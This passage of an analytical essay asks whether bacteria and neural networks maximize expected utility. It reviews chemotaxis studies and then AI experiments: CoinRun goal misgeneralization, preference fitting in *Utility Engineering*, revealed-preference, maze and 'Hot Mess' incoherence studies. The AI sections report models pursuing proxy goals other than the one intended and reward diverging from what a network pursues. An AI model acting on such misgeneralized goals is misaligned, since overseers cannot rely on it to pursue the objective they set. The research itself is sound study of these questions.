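The compromise maximizes the climbing score plus A times the gathering score, with A = 1/2. In Clark and Grant's model, cells swim in one dimension at a constant speed, and noise has no effect. They also gave all the responses the same overall strength, since otherwise a stronger response would always score higher.

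Real cells could have failed this test. Tumbling more at first and less later isn't best for any positive A, so a measured response with that shape would have been dominated. But the test is weak if the observer can choose A after seeing the response, just as it is weak to infer the weight on heating cycles from a thermostat's settings. For example, mutants without CheR and CheB respond to a pulse by tumbling less for about a second, then show no further response. This looks much like the best response for climbing alone, so an observer could treat the mutants as near-perfect maximizers with A = 0.

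Clark and Grant had an independent reason to choose A = 1/2. At that value, the two phases of the response cancel out, so the background concentration doesn't affect the average run length. Run length matters because runs shorter than about a second don't outpace the diffusion of the attractant, while after about ten seconds random turning has taken the cell well off course. When they fitted A to the measured response, they got 0.56, with an average run of 0.9 seconds. The fitted value is good evidence that the normal cell is close to Pareto optimal for these two scores, given the model's assumptions. It doesn't test Wentworth's suggestion about food and energy, because neither score includes the energy a cell spends.

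In *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola (2010) used a single score, the amount of attractant a cell takes up, but considered every possible distribution of attractant. They argue that the measured response is the one with the highest minimum uptake across these distributions. Vergassola's 2009 seminar on the work was titled *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature*. In this game, the bacterium picks a response, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst environment for it.

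A policy that maximizes the worst-case payoff can also maximize expected utility. Consider three of the policies from the Pareto test: A pays 10 in world 1 and nothing in world 2, B pays the reverse, and D pays 7 in world 1 and 6 in world 2. The highest average payoff a system can guarantee in both worlds is about 6.4, which it gets by choosing D ten times in eleven and B otherwise. This mixture also maximizes expected payoff if the probability of world 1 is 4/11. But that probability depends only on the payoffs, not on how often world 1 occurs. Similarly, if the bacterium's response maximizes expected uptake for a worst-case belief, we learn nothing about which gradients its ancestors met.

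A mismatch would have refuted the claim that cells maximize their worst-case uptake, but hardly maximization in general, because a response that isn't best in the worst case may still be best on average for some mixture of environments. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated cells in attractant fields that varied in space and time. They describe a "speculator" that compares the present concentration with its long-term average, tumbles persistently if the present concentration is higher and swims away if it is lower. Where nutrients had a complicated layout that changed slowly, this strategy did as well as *E. coli*'s. The speculator strategy also explains how another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, behaves when grown with oxygen. An observer therefore needs evidence about the environment as well as the cell to conclude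 that a response maximizes average uptake.

### How well the cell uses what it senses

A cell could climb a gradient slowly because it senses badly or because it makes poor use of what it senses. Mattingly and colleagues distinguished these causes. They derived the highest speed at which any cell that runs and tumbles could climb a shallow gradient, given the rate at which it gets information about whether the concentration is rising. They kept the swimming speed, random turning and usual tumble frequency at their measured values. They then estimated the information rate from CheA activity in single cells and measured how fast cells climb.

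A cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second, to know for certain whether the concentration is rising. CheA's activity provides only about 0.035 bits per second in the steepest gradient tested and about 0.002 in the shallowest. Yet the cells climb at 66 per cent of the highest speed possible with that much information. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because reaching the theoretical maximum requires responding to the exact rate of change at each moment, and a real cell needs time to measure it.

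This study could have found that the bacterium climbs much more slowly than it could, since a cell might sense a lot of information and waste most of it. But Mattingly and colleagues didn't set a threshold for how close to the maximum speed a cell must come to count as a maximizer. Their figure is better read as a measure of how far the cell falls short of the fastest climb possible with the information it senses.

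The result looks very different if we compare the cell with what physics allows. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that attractant molecules reach a cell at random, which limits how precisely it can measure a concentration. They argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues calculated how much information the arriving molecules carry about whether the concentration is rising, in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024; published in Nature Physics in 2026 under a different title). In very shallow gradients, CheA's activity contains at most about 1 per cent of that information. The share rises to about 10 per cent in steeper gradients, because even a poor sensor can pick up the signal. The main source of noise is the cell's own signalling system.

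In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) reports simulations in which an ideal cell that used all the available information climbed only a few times faster than a real one. The maximum climbing speed grows with the square root of the information, which helps explain the small difference. A cell that gets a quarter of the information can still climb half as fast as one that gets all of it.

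In a second article, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that a bacterium can lose information and still climb gradients well. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* compares concentrations across its body to choose a direction, so noise sends it the wrong way. *E. coli* picks directions at random and only adjusts how long each run lasts. Noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in shallow gradients these errors cancel on average. This explains why extra noise does little harm to a cell that responds as *E. coli* does, but it doesn't show that the cell couldn't do better, since a cell with a cleaner signal could presumably respond more strongly.

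Whether the cell counts as wasteful therefore depends on which alternatives were available. *E. coli* is clearly dominated for climbing speed if they include any device that physics permits, but it may not be if they include only cells built from similar proteins. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the loss. The cell has to work over a wide range of concentrations, sense many chemicals with the same equipment and perhaps stay near peaks as well as reach them, and better sensing could use too much energy. To narrow these down, they propose checking whether some individual cells or mutants sense much more accurately. If some do, the typical cell's limit can't be a hard constraint of its machinery, and energy use or competing demands become the likely explanation. This would be a good way to determine the alternatives by experiment instead of stipulating them.

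### Receptor activity as a probability

*A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering* (Nakamura and Kobayashi, 2020) provides something close to the map from internal states to beliefs that Biehl and Virgo require. The paper models a cell that swims up or down a gradient, reverses at random times and gets noisy readings of the concentration. Bayes's rule gives the probability Z that the cell is heading down the gradient. Between readings, Z moves back towards its long-run average at a rate R, because the cell may have turned since the last reading. Each reading lowers Z if the concentration seems to be rising and raises it if the concentration seems to be falling.

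Without noise, the equations for Z have the same form as a standard biochemical model of *E. coli*. Receptor activity corresponds to Z, and methylation to the prediction that the cell may have turned. The direction of the effect also makes sense, because active receptors lead to tumbles, and a cell that is probably heading down the gradient should turn.

The theory also predicts how the rate of methylation should depend on receptor activity. With two free parameters, the predicted curve fits the measurements well, including a sharp drop when nearly all the receptors are active. One parameter implies that, before any evidence arrives, the cell assigns a probability of only 28 per cent to heading down the gradient. The curve could easily have had another shape, so the fit is a success for the Bayesian reading.

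The fitted value of R, 0.034 per second, is less encouraging, because a cell that turns as often as *E. coli* does should use a value between about 0.3 and 1. Nakamura and Kobayashi, who assumed that 6 receptors act together, suggest that the true number may be higher, or that cells may tumble less in their natural surroundings than in laboratory liquids. Other estimates of the number of receptors go up to 20, but R is proportional to it, so even 20 would raise R only to about 0.11.

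An observer could remove the discrepancy by supposing that the cell updates perfectly but is convinced that its direction lasts about half a minute instead of a second or two. As with the thermostat in the smaller room, nothing the cell experiences could correct this belief. Nakamura and Kobayashi instead allow that the network may have the right structure without always having the best settings. Biehl and Virgo also require the cell's tumbles to be the best response to its beliefs, but Nakamura and Kobayashi model only the sensing and leave this open. Real cells would fail Biehl and Virgo's definition anyway, because their signalling is noisy.

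### Does a goal predict or compress anything?

The information measurements also limit how much attributing a goal to a single cell can help to predict its behaviour. Suppose one observer knows only how often the cell usually tumbles, while a second also expects it to seek attractant and knows how the concentration around it is changing. On average, the second observer's advantage in predicting tumbles can't exceed the information that reaches the motors, which is at most 0.035 bits per second in the steepest gradient that Mattingly and colleagues tested. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the goal takes about 10 bits, or nearly five minutes of watching one cell. In the shallowest gradient it would take over an hour.

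The goal does much better at predicting where a large population will end up, as in Adler's capillary tubes, because the small biases of many cells add up. So the bacterium passes a test that compares the goal with random swimming, but it does worse on one that compares the goal with the best mechanical rule. The rule "tumble less when the attractant is rising" predicts the same drift, and it predicts the behavior of the mutant that can't use galactose better than "find food" does.

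The rule is also about as short as any description of a goal. Clark and Grant's optimal response needs three fitted numbers: the weight A, the average length of a run and the overall strength of the response. Mattingly and colleagues described CheA's response with a curve that wasn't derived from any goal, and it also has three: its strength, how quickly it starts and how slowly it fades. If we accept the argument for setting A to 1/2 and measure the run length separately, the goal leaves only one number to fit. But we also have to count the statement of the goal and the calculation that derives the response from it. For a single species in simple gradients, the mechanism probably does better on the compression test. A goal could do better if it correctly predicted the responses of many species from their environments.

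The cell reaches the attractant from different starting points and sets off again if something moves it, but it can't learn what its movements achieve. If someone rewired it so that active receptors suppressed tumbles, it would swim away from attractants for the rest of its life. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, the cell alone is therefore not an agent, although the cell and the evolutionary process that shaped it might together be one. Fulda (2013), in *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, uses a less demanding standard and counts bacteria as agents because they reliably respond to opportunities to reach biological goals. Fulda denies that they have to represent those goals, and reserves the term "cognitive agent" for systems that can also act on non-biological goals. This account fits the evidence from chemotaxis reasonably well, but it is a claim about goals and doesn't imply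 that bacteria maximize anything.

### The cell and its lineage

Wentworth's proposed utility function approximates fitness in the ancestral environment, which can differ from fitness in the current one. Swimming towards galactose does nothing for the fitness of a mutant that can't use it, but it did help the mutant's ancestors. Selection for fitness can explain why the cell tracks attractants even if the cell doesn't track fitness itself. Okasha's plankton, which follow the light, are a similar case.

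The economist Arthur Robson asked when selection would favour individuals whose own utility is based on offspring. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, an individual repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how many offspring each tends to produce. Robson finds that a simple rule of thumb, with no beliefs about probabilities, can lead to the evolutionarily best choices, provided it measures success by expected offspring. Conversely, any rule that leads to the best choices whatever the odds must behave as though expected offspring were its utility.

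*E. coli* doesn't meet the condition in this second result. A rule that worked whatever the probabilities would stop favouring galactose once galactose was useless, but the mutant still favours it. Robson's argument therefore gives no reason to attribute a utility for offspring to the single cell. It would apply better to an organism that learns which foods benefit it.

Fitness can also differ from a cell's own success when a lineage hedges its bets. Genetically identical *E. coli* differ in how much time they spend running, and Nakamura and Kobayashi mention studies suggesting that this variation protects a population against uncertain conditions. Suppose there are two kinds of season, equally likely and unpredictable, and two types of cell, each of which leaves four offspring in its own kind of season and none in the other. A lineage with only one type dies out in its first bad season,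 while a lineage that produces both types in equal numbers doubles every season. A cell of either type can expect two offspring, so an observer who looked only at each cell's expected offspring would find no reason for the mixture.

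## Neural networks

As with the bacterium and its lineage, whether a neural network counts as an expected utility maximizer depends on which object we judge. The weights are a fixed list of numbers, often billions of them. A program has to use them to turn inputs into outputs, and the weights and program together define a policy. For a language model, the input is all the text so far, and the output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A sampling step then picks a token. Often we want to judge something narrower, the language model under a particular prompt, such as an instruction to find the way through a maze.

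Suppose a language model plays chess to win or to lose, depending on which the prompt requests. It may be an excellent maximizer under either prompt alone, but the only utility function of the game's result that fits its behavior under both is a constant one. To call the whole policy a maximizer, an observer has to include the prompt in the outcome and assign higher utility to outcomes in which the model does what the prompt requests.

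Users can often set the temperature at which the program samples tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so its policy is deterministic and, by McGregor and colleagues' theorem, uniquely optimal for some environment and goal. At higher temperatures, the same weights produce a random policy, which is not uniquely optimal for any environment and goal. A criterion that classifies the same network differently depending on the temperature is probably measuring the wrong thing.

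### The reward and the goal

A network trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily maximize the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. After training, engineers can delete the code that computes the reward without changing the network's behavior. High reward in training shows only that the policy did well in the situations it met there, and policies with very different aims can do equally well in those situations.

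In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't. Agents made this mistake less often if the coin had sometimes been elsewhere during training.

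If an observer decides beforehand that utility depends on getting the coin, these agents fail much as the mouse that presses lever A under both wirings does. The agents' weights no longer change, so if a defender blames the failure on a false belief that the reward comes from reaching the end, nothing could correct that belief. The same is true of the bacterium that still swims towards useless galactose.

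Reaching the end of the level is a better candidate for what the agents maximize, since it fits their behaviour wherever the coin is. The rule "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" fits equally well, and testing the agents on levels that end on the left would distinguish the two. The experiments show that a network can earn a high reward in training and pursue something else afterwards, but they used small networks trained on one game, so we can't infer from them how often current models do this.

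### A utility function fitted to answers

Language models can also answer questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they labeled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with a single letter.

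The researchers asked a model each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. A model that always replied "A", which is one of Shah's trivial maximizers, would therefore be scored as indifferent between everything. The method excludes this maximizer because the researchers decided in advance that utility can't depend on the label.

They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model to the answers. In this model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly from one question to the next, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

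P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If both variances are 1/2, an outcome whose mean is higher by 1 wins 84 per cent of the time, and one whose mean is higher by 2 wins 98 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well one utility function explained a model's answers by using it to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they report that it predicted 92 per cent of these choices for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes for the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

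A single ranking of 500 outcomes therefore explains most of the answers. This result is nontrivial, since nearly all the ways of answering the 124,750 possible questions contain cycles. But it is weak evidence of a goal. A program that always picked the option with the longer description would also fit a utility function perfectly, apart from ties.

Gambles provide a harder test. In the Thurstonian model, the size of a difference in utility depends on how reliably the language model picks one outcome over the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it using gambles instead, and the two methods needn't agree. Mazeika and colleagues included gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing among the options, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to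 estimate the probabilities themselves, for example for an upcoming election. There is no reason to expect the program that prefers long descriptions to do well on this test.

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the networks with probes, which are simple models trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe predicted choices little better than chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. The larger network evidently contains information about how it will rank the outcomes, though a probe can't show that the network uses this information when it chooses.

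These models are now well behind the leading ones, so the trend with capability matters more than any single score.

### From answers to actions

Critics of the paper objected that answering simple questions consistently is not the same as maximizing utility. People often act against their stated preferences, and there is no obvious reason to expect language models to be different. The critics wanted evidence that one utility function, ideally the one fitted to a model's answers, could explain what the model did in settings where its actions had consequences.

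Mazeika and colleagues give a partial answer. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked how often the reply was the option with the highest fitted utility. This happened more than 60 per cent of the time for the largest models, but only 36.6 per cent of the time for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They conclude that the models' values are correlated with their behaviour in unconstrained situations. In an online discussion of the paper, a defender cited this result as evidence of utility maximization, and a critic replied that naming a painting is just stating a preference. The critic seems right, because the question is hypothetical and the model gives up nothing by answering it.

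#### Writing for a good cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the criticism directly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high for half the entries and low for the other half. Three other language models judged the entries without being told which were which.

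| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2 per cent |
| Urged to perform well against not urged | 76.8 per cent |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2 per cent |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 per cent |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the explanation that the models were already writing as well as they could. A system that maximized the fitted utility and believed the prompt would have written better for the outcomes it preferred.

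The models may not have believed that the competition was real. They wrote worse for harmful causes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the prompt's description of the consequences had some effect. But training could have made the models write worse in response to harmful-sounding text without any belief about what would follow. A defender could also say that the models give far more weight to following instructions than to what the sponsor funds. That would explain the results, but it would also mean that the fitted utility leaves out most of what guides the writing.

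#### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, which also had fewer circular preferences.

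The researchers note that training often rewards models for doing tedious tasks, so the reward doesn't readily explain this aversion. As with CoinRun, knowing the reward isn't enough to predict what the network will pursue. The researchers also found that models preferred questions whose ideal answers resembled what the models write when free to write anything. They call this "leisure"-seeking, but it may only mean that a network tends to pick whatever leads to text it was already likely to produce.

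These experiments come closer to action than hypothetical questions do, but a model's choice determines only which task comes next. They therefore test whether the model's choices are consistent, not whether it will plan or work to get what it prefers.

#### One set of preferences in several games

A more demanding test is to fit a utility function in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with three games about shared resources and collective risks. Its utility function has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the state of the environment.

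A model that takes too much from a shared resource may care little about others, or it may fail to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate its weaknesses as a decision-maker together with its preferences. One of the parameters is a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The value of an action is

Q = expected change in utility now + δ × expected value of the best continuation.

If δ is 1, the player ranks actions by the utility it expects at the end of the game, and if δ is 0, it considers only the next step. Other parameters allow for occasional short-sighted moves, a habit of repeating the last action, and random lapses.

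Abels and colleagues also estimated preferences from 15 standard tests that economists and psychologists use to measure attitudes such as altruism. These estimates did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can explain any policy by adjusting both the goal and the mistakes attributed to the agent. Predicting behaviour in a different game limits this freedom, because the observer has to settle on the preferences before seeing the new behaviour. The result is therefore better evidence for an underlying utility function than a good fit within a single game. However, the fitted function includes a generous allowance for errors, and it describes the model under a particular prompt. The researchers gave the models 24 different personas, and the estimated preferences broadly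 followed the priorities in each persona's instructions, so the same weights can produce players with quite different utilities.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The researchers showed the model a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Because the model could see the whole map, the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

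The model made optimal moves 97 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Walls made a larger difference, with every move optimal on open grids but only 67 per cent in the densest mazes.

The researchers then reflected and rotated the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, which changed the mazes without making them harder. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. A rule such as "keep moving right" would have failed on the changed mazes, so the model passes the kind of test that would distinguish between the two explanations of the CoinRun agents.

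The model did less well when the maze contained a distraction. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

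In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Doing so did not lengthen its path, so a maximizer could do the same. The model succeeded in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it, but with 100 pairs of runs a difference that small could easily be chance.

An observer could explain the detours by giving keys a small utility of their own. This explanation is ad hoc unless it predicts which detours the model makes, for example that it does not collect keys more than a certain number of steps away.

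#### Can't or won't

The model's mistakes in large mazes might mean that it is only weakly goal-directed, or just that it is less able to solve large mazes. Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by measuring a language model's goal-directedness relative to its abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that goal-directedness differs from performance and generalizes across tasks.

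Suppose, for example, that a model has to find the heaviest of several boxes and can weigh them any number of times on an unreliable scale. Separate tests show how accurately it reads the scale and compares numbers. With these abilities, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time if it took enough measurements, while guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. If the model stops early and succeeds 55 per cent of the time, it has gained 35 of the 70 percentage points possible over guessing, so it uses half of its ability.

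A weaker model that can achieve only 55 per cent, and does, would get full marks despite having the same success rate. This seems clearly better than comparing every system with a perfect one. But the method assumes that a model able to do each part of a task can also combine them. If combining them is difficult, the method will count a lack of ability as a lack of effort. A high score also shows only that the model pursues the goal it was given, and the model may have no goal of its own.

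#### Reading the map

A model might also make wrong moves because it represents the maze incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the map from the model's activations. One probe, a small neural network, identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. Its maps were blurred and showed walls poorly, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe recovered less of the map, but the next move became easier to decode from the activations.

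The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the recovered map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because in a fairly open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would be optimal moves even on an irrelevant map. The share of mistakes that were optimal on the recovered map was 88 per cent in mazes with few walls and 37 per cent in the densest ones, as one would expect if chance played a part. The real maze also explained the moves better overall, with about 87 per cent of them optimal, compared with 82.5 per cent on the recovered map.

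The match improved when the researchers considered up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal. They took this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But if a move counts as a match when it suits any candidate position, adding candidates can raise the match but never lower it. A fairer test would weight the positions by their probabilities and check whether each move was best on average.

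Even if the map is accurate, the model might not use it to choose moves. To test this, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. In the thermostat example, altering the controller's stored estimate of the heating rate would make it widen its temperature band. Nobody has yet shown that the map recovered from this model affects its behavior in the same way.

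### Systematic and random errors

When a network fails at a task, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently or acting without any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to distinguish these by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

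The table shows three simple cases for a four-option question whose correct answer is A. It uses squared error, one of several versions of the measure that the researchers tried.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90 per cent of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

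The last model is by far the best at the task but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure reflects what a model's errors are like, regardless of how many it makes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had more incoherent errors but were about as accurate as the others.

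The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as incoherent as those of smaller models, or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

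#### The dispute over "incoherence"

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this definition has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its bias one in a million, nearly all of its error is variance, but this is no reason to think it can't pursue a goal. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the results for model size are mixed at best. The small networks in the imitation experiment had a high bias because they couldn't follow the algorithm, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

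One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. Another researcher replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock was supposed to do.

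That reply is correct, and it means that the measure, like most criteria that avoid triviality, depends on a target chosen in advance. A different critic pointed out another possible explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. The questions may simply be written in a way that lets a long argument reach more of the possible answers than a short one can.

The larger problem for judging maximization is that consistent errors are not the same as a consistent goal. A model that always answers B may have the goal of answering correctly but a false belief about which answer is correct. Varied wrong answers may come from a model that has the goal of avoiding the correct answer and is indifferent among the rest. Lowering the temperature to zero would also remove the variance from sampling without changing the model's weights.

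Hägele and colleagues separate two sources of bias. The first is the difference between what a network does and what training rewarded, and the second is the difference between what training rewarded and what the designers intended. The CoinRun failure is of the first kind, since training did reward getting the coin. It would have been of the second kind if the designers had mistakenly rewarded reaching the end of the level. The researchers think their own tasks involved little of the second kind, but they expect it to dominate in more capable models when the training objective is badly specified. They did the research in the summer of 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

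### Which criteria have been tried

Researchers have applied some of the criteria to networks far more thoroughly than others.

| Criterion | Tests on networks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes fixed in advance | Choices between described outcomes, tasks or budgets | Largely consistent, and more so in more capable models |
| Better prediction | Fitted utilities used to predict new behaviour | Good for similar questions, mixed across games, no better than chance for quality of work |
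| Robustness to changed circumstances | CoinRun with the coin moved, altered mazes | CoinRun agents often ignore the coin; the maze agent mostly passes but useless keys distract it |
| Internal states readable as beliefs | Probes for maps, plans and utilities | The information is there, with little evidence that it guides action |
| Pareto optimality | No direct test in these studies | Open |
| Compression | Informal arguments and small simulated worlds | Open |

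A Pareto test would be fairly easy to design. A reasoning model divides limited computing time among many questions, so an observer could fix accuracy and time as the two resources. Suppose a model spends an extra minute on one question to raise its chance of success by 1 percentage point, and stops a minute early on another where that minute would have raised it by 20. Moving the minute to the second question would produce more correct answers on average in the same total time, so the model's policy is dominated. The finding that longer attempts at a question are about as accurate as shorter ones suggests that some models waste time in this way. But a model may be unable to predict which questions would benefit from more time, and the test would have to allow for that.

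*Utility Engineering* gives enough figures to estimate compression roughly, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. If each of the 124,750 possible questions has a one-letter answer, listing GPT-4o's answers takes 124,750 bits. Given a utility function that predicts 92 per cent of them, recording the answers takes about 0.4 bits each, or about 50,000 bits. Even with 10 bits for each of the 500 utilities, the total is less than half the original length. This is much better than random guessing, but a mechanical rule that scored each description for how pleasant it sounded could compress the answers equally well. Comparing the two would mean looking for the best such rule, as Orseau and colleagues did with devices in their grid world.

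Methods that score a whole policy have different problems. Maximum entropy goal-directedness requires a list of the variables that utility may depend on, and it isn't obvious what to list for a system that can write any text. Xu and Rivera's classifier, which looks for policies that resemble solutions to randomly chosen problems, gave inconclusive results even for a simulated taxi.

Biehl and Virgo's criterion would be the most informative to try next, because it tests whether beliefs change correctly as evidence arrives. The maze experiments couldn't test this because the model was given the whole map from the start. Arghal and colleagues chose that design partly because language models, including leading ones, did badly in partially visible mazes, often revisiting the same places. In such a maze, an experimenter could reveal one wall at a time and check whether the recovered map changes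 as Bayes's rule requires, and whether the next move follows from the new map.
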